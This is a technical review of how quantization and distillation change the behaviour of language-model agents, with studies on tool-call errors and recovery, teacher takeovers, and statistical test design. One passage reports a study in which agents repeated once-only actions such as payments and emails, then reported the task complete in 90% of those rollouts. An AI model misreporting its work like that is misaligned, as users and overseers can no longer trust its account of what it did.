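Even on matched tasks, the results for Qwen2.5-7B changed direction with the prompt. The 4-bit version was 50 points ahead with one prompt and 35 points behind with another. Each of these comparisons had only ten matched tasks and no full-precision version, so Hu's results don't show that quantization weakens recovery, but they make it risky to generalize from one prompt or one recovery rate.

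### A prompt that repairs invalid calls

Jang and colleagues also tried to prevent the extra errors by adding a program that checks each tool call before it runs. If the tool does not exist or the inputs are invalid, the program sends the agent an error message describing the problem and prompts it for a corrected call, up to three times.

With this check, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named unavailable tools fell from 38.3% to 2.9% at 4 bits and from 19.5% to 0.4% at full precision. The 4-bit version's score rose by 5.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 10.8) to 71.3%.

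Much of the fall in errors comes from how the researchers counted them. The program rejects invalid calls before they reach the benchmark, so they don't count as failed tool calls. In one published example, the program rejected eight invalid attempts, but the log lists no calls to unavailable tools. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from the agent learning from the messages and how much came from the program catching its mistakes.

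The higher score does not have this problem, but it is less certain than the interval suggests. It was the only significant change among 15 combinations of model and precision, and its p-value of 0.017 would not be significant after a simple correction for 15 tests. The original's score also rose by 2.2 points, and the 3.7-point difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

Fixing the tool calls might not be enough, as a pair of rollouts shows. In both, the customer was abroad and could not send picture messages. Both agents noticed that the phone was on a slow network and told the customer how to change the setting. The original agent had also switched on roaming for the customer's line, and it solved the task. After the 4-bit agent's fix, the customer still could not send messages, and the agent used up its budget calling a tool it did not have. Jang and colleagues attribute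 this failure to the invalid calls rather than the agent's reasoning. But the published excerpt does not show the 4-bit agent switching on roaming, so the agent may also have missed half of the solution.

### Coding agents that test their own programs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) studied whether coding agents can make up for damage from quantization by running their code, reading the error messages and trying again. They gave four models 115 competition programming problems, three times each. An agent could run its code on test inputs and revise it, with a limit of about five runs.

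None of the eight comparisons between an original model and a 4-bit version showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy. This is only weak evidence that accuracy was preserved, because even the best original solved just 13.9% of the problems. With AWQ, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model succeeded in 37 of 345 attempts, down from 48. It lost nearly a quarter of its successes, but its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The drop was borderline significant before correction. The 4-bit version scored lower than the original in all six Qwen comparisons, while both 4-bit versions of Devstral, a model built for coding agents, scored slightly higher.

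The way the models solved problems changed more clearly.

| Model and version | Solved without running code | Solved after running code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original | 17 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B, AWQ | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen 7B, GPTQ | 3 | 20 |
| Devstral, original | 13 | 3 |
| Devstral, AWQ | 17 | 4 |
| Devstral, GPTQ | 19 | 0 |

The 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen 7B solved nearly as many problems as the original (25 compared with 27), but it ran its code before answering each of the 25. The original had solved eight of those 25 without running any code. The AWQ version's first drafts may have been worse, so that it needed the feedback to correct them. But the prompt told every agent to test its code before answering, so the AWQ version may just have followed this instruction more often.

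Some evidence points to worse first drafts. The AWQ version made no valid tool call in about 90 of its 345 attempts, and it solved none of those problems. But those problems might have been the hardest. A fairer test would save the first program from every attempt and score it before the agent receives any feedback.

Devstral changed in the opposite direction. With GPTQ, the share of attempts in which it ran any code fell from 8.7% to 1.2%. Most of its attempted tool calls did not follow the required format even at full precision, and quantization also made it attempt them less often. After quantization, its failed programs crashed less often and more often gave wrong answers or ran out of time. The model's accuracy did not fall, but someone who relies on crashes to catch bad code would notice this change.

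### Changing one action at a time

When a compressed agent takes a different route and fails, the lower precision may not be the cause, because the original might also have failed if something else had slightly changed its route. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* by returning to the same point in a rollout and trying different continuations.

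The researchers first let a 4-bit agent work until it reached a decision where the original model would have used tools differently. They saved the conversation, the databases and the remaining budget. From this restored state, either model could take the next action and either could continue afterwards, which gave four ways to finish the same task.

In one airline task, the 4-bit model looked up a reservation number that did not exist, while the original looked up the customer's profile. The four continuations had these results:

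| Next action from | 4-bit model continues | Original continues |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit model | Fails | Fails |
| Original | Fails | Succeeds |

The better action helped only when the original model also chose the actions that followed. A test that replaced one action and then returned control to the 4-bit model would have missed this benefit.

Lyu and colleagues tested 4-bit versions of two Qwen3 models on 85 retail and airline tasks, 20 times each, with a small change to the prompt each time. The table shows what happened when they replaced one of the 4-bit model's actions with the original model's and let the 4-bit model continue. They call a change from failure to success a rescue and a change from success to failure a damage. Rollouts in which the 4-bit and original models never differed in their use of tools count as unchanged.

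| 4-bit model | Rescues | Damages | Outcomes changed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 6.8% | 8.7% | 15.5% | −1.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ-style | 9.8% | 10.1% | 19.9% | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | 10.4% | 7.5% | 17.9% | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AWQ-style | 11.4% | 9.5% | 20.9% | +1.9 |

Replacing one of the compressed agent's actions with the original model's action changed 15.5% to 20.9% of outcomes, but it caused nearly as many failures as it fixed. The average net gain was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +3.4. On 34 new telecom tasks, the replacement led to a net loss of 4.6 points.

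Changes unrelated to the number of bits also altered outcomes. The researchers made a second 4-bit copy of each model with the same method, but drew a different calibration sample from the same tasks. Replacing an action with one from the second copy changed 17.7% of outcomes, compared with 16.8% when the action came from the original. In another test, they only reversed the order of the inputs in a tool call, for example by writing the line number before the customer number. The call did the same thing, but 6.7% of outcomes changed, compared with 9.0% when they used the original's action at the same points.

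These comparisons do not rule out a real effect of precision. At 510 shared decisions, replacing the second 4-bit copy's action with the original's added 1.0 point when the 4-bit model continued, but the interval ran from −4.2 to +6.2 points. When the replacement model supplied the action and also finished the task, the original changed more outcomes than the second copy (193 compared with 149 of 1,020), though some of those changes were for the worse.

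### What a changed route can prove

Rescues and damages nearly balanced because the 4-bit agents in this experiment were about as successful as the originals when each worked alone. The 4-bit agents' average success rate was 1.5 points higher, a difference well within what chance could produce. If compression has not lowered success overall, there is little reason to expect the original's actions to save more tasks than they spoil.

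The same method detected the greater harm that compression did at lower precision. With Qwen3-8B's weights rounded to 3 bits, replacing a single action with the original model's had almost no net effect on success (−0.4 points). Letting the original model supply that action and finish the task raised success by 18.4 points (interval 9.4 to 28.2). The compressed model probably made too many later errors for one better action to help much. Two of the five lower-precision settings showed a clear gain when the original model took over.

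A changed route or outcome is therefore not enough to show that fewer bits caused harm. The losses have to outnumber the gains, and the difference should be larger than that produced by another copy with the same number of bits. An individual example is especially weak evidence. When Lyu and colleagues repeated 39 of the changed outcomes with a different model playing the customer, 7 of the changes recurred in the same direction, 6 reversed, and 26 disappeared. The new customer model also gave more random answers, so this test cannot separate the effect of changing the customer model from that of chance.

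The same caution applies to the Gemma results. The 4-bit agent succeeded less often on 33 telecom tasks, more often on 26 and equally often on 55, which is consistent with no harm to final success. But random changes of route would not normally produce the increase in calls to unavailable tools, which went strongly in one direction and was about the same size on tasks where the original made few such errors as on tasks where it made many. Jang and colleagues tested only one 4-bit copy of the model, so a second copy would be needed to show whether the problem comes from 4-bit weights in general or from that copy.

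Lyu and colleagues also tried using the original model only when the 4-bit model was uncertain. At the highest of three selection rates, this rule selected 27 decisions where the original's action changed the outcome, compared with about 14 expected from random selection. But the change turned failure into success in 16 cases and success into failure in 11, and the net benefit was not clearly better than chance.

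### When a recovered error still matters

There is a good case for disregarding the errors in the Gemma study when the customer's phone works at the end, because a call to an unavailable tool only returns an error message. Similarly, a coding agent harms no one if it crashes a program in an isolated test environment and then fixes it. In applications like these, counting every recovered error as a failure would make a compressed model look worse than it is.

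Recovery takes time and computation. The 4-bit Gemma agent made 29% more tool calls than the original and needed about 10% more turns. If its turns were as long as the original's and ran 1.3 times as fast, a task would still take about 15% less time despite the extra turns (1.10 / 1.3 = 0.85). The number of tokens may matter more than the number of turns. In *SteerDistill* (2026), successful τ²-bench tasks took an average of 4,100 to 5,200 output tokens with existing quantization methods, compared with 3,900 for the original model.

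The more serious harm comes from actions that cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those with permanent effects. For example, looking up an order changes nothing, but an email cannot be unsent. If an agent takes an action of the last two kinds by mistake, better reasoning afterwards cannot fully undo the harm.

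An error message can lead an agent to repeat an action that has already succeeded. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools that carry out a request but then return an error or no answer. An agent that retries may make the same payment twice. The paper's remedy is to check whether the first attempt worked before retrying.

Agents do not reliably notice these duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) examined 1,279 rollouts in which an agent had repeated an action that should have happened only once. The agent reported completing the task in 90% of them. The agents were no more careful with irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than with others. The study did not compare original and compressed models, but if compression leads an agent to retry more often after unclear errors, it will create more opportunities for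 duplicates.

There is no direct evidence yet that compression makes agents take harmful actions. Almost all of the extra errors in the telecom study were tool calls that could not run, and most of the failed calls in retail were unsuccessful searches for a customer. The final score might not reveal a more harmful error, at least in telecom, where the benchmark checks only whether certain conditions hold at the end. An agent could fix the phone, make an unnecessary change to the account and still pass.

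Testers can account for these differences by setting a separate error budget for each kind of error. They could allow an agent several failed searches but no duplicate payments, then calculate S(K) for each kind. A shop might accept a compressed agent that needs three attempts to find a customer, but it would not accept one that sometimes issues a refund twice, even if both solve the same share of tasks.

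## Distilled students on their own trajectories

A student can imitate its teacher closely and still fail when it acts alone. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from recorded trajectories, each listing the teacher's actions in one rollout and their results. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, point out that such a student gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. For example, if the task is to find a mug and the teacher usually opens the right cupboard first, few trajectories will include three empty cupboards. A student that finds three empty cupboards might keep searching the same three, and a test on the teacher's trajectories would be unlikely to reveal this.

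Four other tests put the student in situations of this kind.

### Scoring the student on its own histories

1. Let the student attempt the tasks alone, and save each response with the history before it.
2. Give the teacher the same histories, and calculate the probability it assigns to each token the student wrote.
3. Average the difference over the tokens of each response:

disagreement = average of [log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability)]

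If the student gave its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.6, the differences in log probability are 1.61 and −0.41. The disagreement is their average, 0.60. Over many responses, this average estimates the KL divergence between the two models.

To see how much a test on recordings misses, testers need the same figure for the teacher's histories. They can get it by having the student write one response at each recorded turn.

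The teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher can work from what the student has already written. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight sets of mathematics problems. They cut off a small student's solutions after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had a 4-billion-weight teacher finish them. The teacher could correct the student's work but not delete it.

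| Teacher | Solving from the start | Continuing the student's work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 4.1 points |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 61.6% | 54.2% | 7.4 points |
| After reinforcement learning on the student's partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% | 3.5 points |

The student solved only 22.5% of the problems by itself, so continuing from its unfinished work lowered the teacher's performance fairly little. Ordinary training improved the teacher's own problem solving but hardly improved its ability to continue the student's attempts. The teacher in the last row solved slightly fewer problems alone than the one above it but produced the better student (41.3% against 39.4% with standard on-policy distillation).

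### Letting the teacher take over

Testers can also have the teacher take over partway through the student's rollouts, as suggested earlier for robot policies. They run the teacher several times from the same point, then compare its success rate with the student's from that point and with the teacher's own rate on the same tasks from the beginning. If the teacher fails after taking over, either the student had already spoiled the task or the task was too hard to begin with. Only the comparison with the teacher's rate from the beginning can distinguish these two cases.

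Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, ran such takeovers in three text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B and the student was Qwen3.5-4B before any distillation. They found the turn with the highest disagreement in each of the student's rollouts and kept it if it came at turn five or later. The teacher took over eight times from each of these turns.

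| Environment | States | Student finished | Teacher finished | Student's failures that the teacher rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 814 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 45.2% |
| WebShop | 689 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 682 | 18.6% | 27.5% | 51.7% |

The last column counts one success in eight attempts as a rescue, so it looks more impressive than it is. A model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would get a rescue 44% of the time. The success rates are a fairer comparison, and on those the teacher leads by 4 to 9 points. Some of that lead may be luck, because the teacher takes over just before the response to which it assigned the lowest probability, and a second attempt by the student might also have gone better. Giving the student eight new attempts from each state would settle whether luck explains part of the lead.

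The result held in 11 of 12 combinations of teacher, student and environment, where the teacher succeeded more often after taking over than the student had alone. One larger teacher also did better when a student started the task. It completed only 2.9% of WebShop tasks alone, mostly because it answered without calling a tool, but 14% and 32% when it took over from two different students.

### Why compounding error may not be the whole explanation

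Zhao and Yu argue that compounding error only partly explains the failures of on-policy distillation for agents. Many researchers think these failures occur because the student's mistakes lead it into situations where the teacher can no longer give useful guidance, but the teacher could often finish the task from the states where the two models disagreed most.

The paper attributes this failure to the teacher's scoring, which rates each token without knowing how the rollout will end. Looking around the room once more is reasonable at each step, but an agent that keeps looking runs out of turns (the limit is 30 in two of the environments and 15 in WebShop). Reinforcement learning would give such a rollout no reward, but the teacher's token scores don't penalize delay.

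To test this, Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers and had it score the student's words again. The teacher's probabilities fell by 8–13% for hedging words such as "maybe", 6–17% for searching words such as "look", and 4–5% for the rest of the student's reasoning. The prompt labeled the takeover as a successful expert solution, so showing the teacher a failed takeover with the same label would be a useful control.

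They then trained the teacher to give these better-informed scores without seeing a takeover, and used it for ordinary on-policy distillation.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, student of the original teacher | 65.8% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Success, student of the retrained teacher | 81.9% | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| Out of turns, original teacher acting alone | 39.8% | 56.7% | 35.7% |
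| Out of turns, student of the original teacher | 34.3% | 55.9% | 31.9% |
| Out of turns, student of the retrained teacher | 19.5% | 27.5% | 17.1% |

The last three rows cover only the test tasks most like the training tasks. The original teacher's student was almost as slow as the teacher. The retrained teacher's student saved turns mostly on searching, as the explanation predicts. However, just training the teacher on its successful takeovers produced about half to two-thirds of each improvement in success, so part of the benefit may come from the teacher getting better at the tasks.

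The takeover results are also consistent with substantial compounding error. The teacher completed 63% of ALFWorld tasks and 34% of WebShop tasks when it worked alone from the start, compared with 44% and 10% when it took over from the student's states. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different and the student's states came from rollouts that were still unfinished after four turns. But we would expect this gap if the student's earlier actions had made success less likely without making it impossible.

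### Starting from a known mistake

A recovery test begins with a mistake that testers choose. They might take a successful rollout, insert an action that opens the wrong drawer or writes to a missing file, and let the student continue. They also run the student from the same point without the mistake, and give it the same number of remaining turns. The teacher does both as well. Here is an invented example:

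| | Success without the mistake | Success after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Student | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The student performs almost as well as its teacher until a mistake is inserted, and then its score drops 20 points more than the teacher's. Because every run contains the same mistake, this test avoids a problem in the study of the quantized Gemma agent, where the two versions' recovery rates came from different sets of rollouts. The most useful mistakes to insert are probably those that appear often in the student's own logs.

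Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, did roughly the reverse by removing a likely mistake. In 1,000 failed rollouts from the same three environments, they replaced one of the student's actions with the teacher's and let the student continue alone. This improved the reward in about 31% of rollouts when they chose a turn with high disagreement, compared with 6% when they chose a turn at random. Disagreement therefore helps find the turns that matter. But about 19% of the replacements at high-disagreement turns made the result worse, presumably by lowering a partial score, so high disagreement doesn't prove that the student made a mistake.

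### Trying again with and without guidance

*SteerDistill* describes a diagnostic for quantized students whose teacher is the full-precision original. It compares a failed rollout by the student with a successful one by the teacher and finds the first turn where their effects on the environment differ. Two different commands may have the same effect, so comparing actions would raise false alarms. The student then gets four attempts from the state just before that turn.

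On the multi-turn tasks of BFCL V4, a tool-use benchmark, the student got at least one of its four attempts right at only 9.6% of these turns. When the teacher wrote it a hint before each attempt, the figure rose to 82.3%.

The teacher had a large advantage because it could see both the failed response and the successful rollout, and it revised its hint after every failed attempt. In one case, the student had tried to write to a file that did not exist, and the hint told it to create the file first. The 82.3% therefore shows that the student could usually carry out the right action once the teacher had pointed out what it had overlooked, not that it could have found the action alone.

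The 9.6% rate is harder to interpret. The student had already got these turns wrong, so a low rate suggests its errors were systematic rather than random. But the paper's benchmark runs on BFCL V4 used a temperature of 0.001, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical. If the diagnostic used the same setting, four attempts were little better than one. Having both the student and the original model retry from the same states at a higher temperature would show how much of the weakness comes from quantization.

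After training on the corrected turns, the student sometimes recovered from errors without hints. In one rollout, after a write failed, it created the missing file and tried again. The paper gives two such examples but no recovery rate.

### Evidence that off-policy training can do as well

In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for on-policy distillation over off-policy distillation. On-policy distillation should produce better agents if students fail because they never practise on their own histories. The researchers made specialist teachers by training copies of a model on different tasks with reinforcement learning, then distilled the specialists into another copy. They tuned each distillation method separately and trained off-policy students only on successful teacher rollouts.

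One experiment combined three specialist teacher agents, one each for ALFWorld, WebShop and database queries. The students acted alone in the tests, so the results are closed-loop evidence. The table shows how much of the teachers' improvement over the starting model each student gained.

| Model | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 95.1% | 97.9% |
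| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 99.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, a full on-policy run took 416 GPU-hours and an off-policy run took 18. Recording the teachers' rollouts took another 45, but developers can reuse the rollouts. Even if we count all 45 toward a single off-policy run, on-policy training used 6.6 times as many GPU-hours.

Xie and colleagues also reran four published comparisons with better-tuned off-policy training on successful rollouts.

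| Task | Published on-policy lead | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and instructions | 5.5 points | 0.5 |
| School mathematics | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Mathematics with a Python tool | 6.0 | 0.1 |

The off-policy student's published score on ALFWorld was 28.8%. In the rerun, it scored 65.7% even before tuning, perhaps because it was trained on every action in a rollout instead of only the last message. On-policy students still scored slightly higher in all four cases. In three of the cases, the researchers tuned the methods on the benchmarks they report, so those scores are probably a little too high.

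The same doubt applies to other comparisons. In the *SteerDistill* experiments, a 4-bit Qwen3-8B averaged 50.4 on five agent benchmarks after on-policy distillation and 48.5 after off-policy distillation. Both methods used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Xie and colleagues found that changing this rate alone could change an off-policy student's score by up to 11.3 points.

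Zhao and Yu's explanation may also account for some of the tie. A successful rollout cannot contain an endless search, so keeping only successes gives the student information about endings that it cannot get from token scores. In Xie and colleagues' agent experiment, discarding the failures raised the off-policy student's share of the teachers' gain by 7.0 points but hardly helped the on-policy student.

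When the teachers were larger than the student, off-policy training lowered the student's scores outside the agent tasks more than on-policy training did. With 8-billion-weight teachers, the 1.7-billion-weight student gained 99.3% of the teachers' improvement on the agent tasks when trained off-policy and 73.3% when trained on-policy. But its scores on other kinds of test fell by 14.8 points off-policy and 3.3 points on-policy. A developer who tested only the agent tasks would miss these drops.

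### When low loss on the teacher's trajectories is enough

Xie and colleagues also worked out when a student trained on recordings must behave like its teacher. The probability of a complete rollout is the product of the probabilities of every token the agent writes and every response from the environment. The environment responds to the same action in the same way whoever is acting, so its terms cancel when we divide the teacher's probability by the student's:

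log(teacher's probability of the rollout / student's) = Σ log(teacher's probability of the token / student's)

Averaged over the teacher's rollouts, the right-hand side is the sum of the KL divergences at each token, measured entirely on the teacher's trajectories. Call this total L. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then gives

difference in success rate ≤ √(L / 2)

Recordings of the teacher can be enough because a student that often left the teacher's path would have to give the teacher's actions a low probability at the points where it left, which would make the loss L large. Foster and colleagues likewise found that ordinary imitation can avoid a penalty that grows with the square of the task's length.

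The limit depends on the total, though, and developers usually look at the average per token. For rollouts of 3,000 tokens:

| Average KL per token | Total (L) | Largest possible difference in success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.003 | 3.9 points |
| 0.00001 | 0.03 | 12.2 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 38.7 points |
| 0.001 | 3 | No limit |

A student with an average as low as 0.001 could still fail every task its teacher completes, or it could do perfectly well. The only way to find out is to run it.

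The guarantee has other conditions. Both models must sample at temperature 1 and end rollouts under the same rules. The loss must be an average over everything the teacher might do, so testers should estimate it on held-out trajectories, which the student can't have memorized in training. They should also use the KL divergence, because the ordinary next-token loss includes the teacher's own uncertainty. If developers keep only successful rollouts, the student learns to imitate the teacher's successes, and the limit no longer applies to the difference between the student and the teacher's usual behaviour.

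Finally, the student must be able to get L close to zero. A copy of the model the teacher started from can do this in principle, at least for one teacher at a time, but a much smaller student may not be able to.

### Video generators that continue their own frames

The same problem arises in video generators that produce each frame, or short block of frames, from the ones before. If such a model trains only on real earlier frames, it never learns to continue from a slightly blurred or discoloured frame of its own. *Self Forcing* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a distillation method in which the student generates a whole clip from its own earlier frames and the training penalty applies to the finished clip. This reduced the build-up of errors in videos no longer than the training clips, but quality still declined in much longer ones.

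Testers cannot detect such a decline from scores on short clips. Suppose two generators score 0.80 for the first five seconds. One stays at 0.80, while the other then loses 0.01 per second and falls to 0.25 after a minute. A five-second test would rate them equal. Testers should generate videos as long as users will need, score each stretch separately, and compare the results with the teacher's at the lengths it can produce. They should also measure movement, because a generator that has frozen on a sharp image can keep a high score for picture quality.

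## Designing a comparison that can find a difference

Most of these tests produce two success rates a few points apart, and testers have to decide whether compression caused the difference. They can miss a real loss if they use too few tasks. If they don't check how much the scores vary by chance, they can also mistake that variation for damage.

### A test for paired outcomes

When both models attempt the same tasks, only the flips show which model is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the original gets right, and c the number that only the compressed model gets right. If the models are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test gives the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In its exact one-sided form, which looks only for losses, this is the chance of b or more heads in b + c tosses:

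p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is 0.10 with 30 losses and 20 gains, and 0.003 with 35 losses and 15 gains.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied this test to compressed Llama and Mistral models on up to 25,282 questions. Running attention and the key-value cache in 8 bits lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002) and that of Llama 3.3 70B by 0.29 points (p = 0.025). They count both as real losses, but the 70B result is one of 13 such comparisons and would not remain significant after a simple correction for that number.

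Pooling the questions can hide a loss on one question set. Storing only the weights in 8 bits lowered the smaller Llama model's overall score by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). A second test, using only the worst question set and correcting for having picked the worst, gave p = 0.014.

### When "no significant difference" means too little data

Suppose an original model and its compressed version attempt the same 100 tasks. The compressed model fails seven tasks that the original passes, and passes three that the original fails. It scores 4 points worse, but p = 0.17, so one could truthfully report no significant loss. Yet the 90% interval for the change runs from −9.2 to +1.2 points, so the true loss could be 9 points.

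An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by an unacceptable amount. Testers choose a limit, the largest difference they would accept, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the limit and one against a gain that large. At the 5% level, both succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the limits. Someone replacing a model usually worries only about losses, in which case only the lower end of the interval matters.

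These invented results show how the two kinds of test combine when the limit is a 2-point loss.

| Measured change | 90% interval | Significant loss? | Loss of 2 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.0 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| −1.5 | −4.0 to +1.0 | No | No |
| −4.0 | −5.5 to −2.5 | Yes | No |

The model in the second row is measurably worse than the original but still acceptable. The third row calls for more data.

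### How many tasks to run

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* gives a formula that leads to the number of pairs, m, needed to detect a loss δ when a share ρ of the outcomes flip:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ρ / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the loss. For a 2-point loss with 10% flips, m = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960.

A sample of 1,960 pairs would contain about 196 flips, with 39 more losses than gains. If the models were equally good, the gap between losses and gains would have a standard deviation of √196 = 14, so the expected gap of 39 is 2.8 standard deviations. That is 0.84 above the 1.96 required for significance, and random variation will put the observed gap below the threshold in one test out of five.

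If the models attempt different tasks, the number for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / δ²

where p is now the success rate. Near 87%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2262 / 0.0004, or about 4,400 tasks for each model. The paired design needs 3,920 runs in total and the unpaired design almost 8,900.

Halving the loss that testers want to detect quadruples the number of pairs they need, and doubling the flip rate doubles it. For an equivalence test to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss with 10% flips, testers need about 1,550 pairs if the compressed model is truly as good as the original. If it is actually 1 point worse, they need about 6,200, because the true loss is then only 1 point below the 2-point limit.

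Repeated attempts at the same task count for less than new tasks. If testers run each task k times, and r is the correlation between the differences measured on repeats of one task, they need

tasks = m × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With four attempts and r = 0.3, 1,960 pairs become about 930 tasks and 3,720 runs for each model.

All of this depends on a flip rate that testers have to guess beforehand. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* recommends recording the guess and the detectable loss it implies, then recalculating if the real flip rate is higher. It also recommends describing a measured effect smaller than that loss as undetectable at that sample size, not as "small", which would claim more than the data show.

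### The LoopQ benchmark's figures

Some published results for compressed robot policies rest on far fewer runs. QuantVLA's developers used 50 rollouts for each of the four LIBERO suites, or 200 in total. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that the average success rate then has a 95% interval of ±4.7 points, and that such a test reliably detects only differences above 9.4 points. Both figures match the formulas at a success rate near 87%:

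1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 200) = 4.7 points

2.80 × √(2 × 0.87 × 0.13 / 200) = 9.4 points

The second figure is twice the first because it accounts for the uncertainty in two policies and includes the margin needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. QuantVLA's developers reported that their compressed policy beat the original by 1.5 points. Bukhari and colleagues ran 2,000 rollouts of each policy and found the compressed one 0.2 points behind.

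They estimate that their own 2,000 rollouts can detect a difference of 1.6 points. Running ten times as many rollouts would reduce the detectable difference only from 9.4 points to about 3. The rest of the improvement comes from a different success rate, since the formula gives 1.6 points at a success rate of about 96.5%, where results vary less. At that rate, even 200 rollouts would detect a difference of about 5 points.

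### Running the original against itself

Flips also occur without compression, so testers need a null comparison, in which they know the true difference is zero. The simplest is to run the original model twice. When Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, 1.3% of answers flipped. Changing the serving software, the type of processor or the number of processors flipped 2.4–2.8% of answers. None of these changes caused a significant loss.

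The flip rate was also a poor predictor of accuracy loss. One 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of answers and lost no accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost the 0.79 points described above.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) built null comparisons into a test of longer answers. An AI judge rated each answer to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Kaplan sampled the original twice per prompt and compared every other version with the average of those two ratings. He set an equivalence limit of ±0.3 points before the main run.

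One null comparison was between the two samples from the original model. The other used speculative decoding, in which a 4-bit model drafted tokens and the original checked them. Under the strict checking rule, the output probabilities match the original's, apart from rounding, so any clear difference in ratings points to a fault in the program. This comparison exposed two such faults during development.

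Kaplan also included positive controls, versions already known to be worse, to confirm that the test could detect damage. One skipped many of the model's layers and had lost 0.59 points in an earlier experiment. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Change in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original, second sample against first | −0.05 | −0.18 to +0.08 |
| Strict speculative decoding | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 |
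| 4-bit | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.12 |
| 3-bit | −0.70 | −0.85 to −0.55 |
| Positive control | −1.07 | −1.26 to −0.87 |

The 4-bit model passed the equivalence test on all prompts together, but not on the Chinese prompts alone. There were only 40 Chinese prompts, and the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.10. That interval includes zero, so the difference from the original model was not significant. But even the narrower 90% interval extends below −0.3, so the result does not support the claim in Kaplan's summary that the two models were indistinguishable in Chinese at the same ±0.3 resolution.

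On Llama-3.1-8B, strict speculative decoding scored 0.14 points below the original, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. Kaplan could not establish the cause. Until someone does, a loss of that size in a compressed Llama model run through the same program would be hard to attribute to compression.

The null comparison also provides a baseline for flips. On 40 hard mathematics and programming problems, two samples from the original Qwen model differed in correctness on nine. The 4-bit model differed from the original on five, so those flips are not evidence of damage. Most of this noise comes from random token sampling. The judge accounted for 8% of the variance in the paired scores, so more prompts would help much more than a better judge. The 220 prompts gave an interval of about ±0.11, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would require about 1,100 prompts.

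### Noise from caching

Even at temperature 0, an agent's answers can depend on what the server processed earlier. Serving software usually saves the key-value cache and reuses it when a new request starts with the same text. This prefix caching saves a lot of computation for agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. But reuse can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. That can be enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and lead the agent to take different actions.

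In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) ran 80 multi-turn tool-use episodes at temperature 0, sending one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs were identical in every token. With Qwen2.5-7B and a single order of episodes, turning caching on changed 36.2% of episodes at 16 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits. Over ten random orders, with a second layer of caching disabled, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%.

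An episode counts as changed here if at least one token differed, which is weak evidence of any effect on success. The models solved too few of these tasks to show such an effect, so Patodiya also used school mathematics problems. In 1,300 comparisons, caching made 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong, so there was no detectable loss.

The 4-bit weights themselves were not the main reason for the extra changes. When Patodiya converted the weights back to 16-bit numbers and used the software's 16-bit arithmetic, caching changed only 33.4% of episodes. The effect may therefore be smaller or larger in other serving software.

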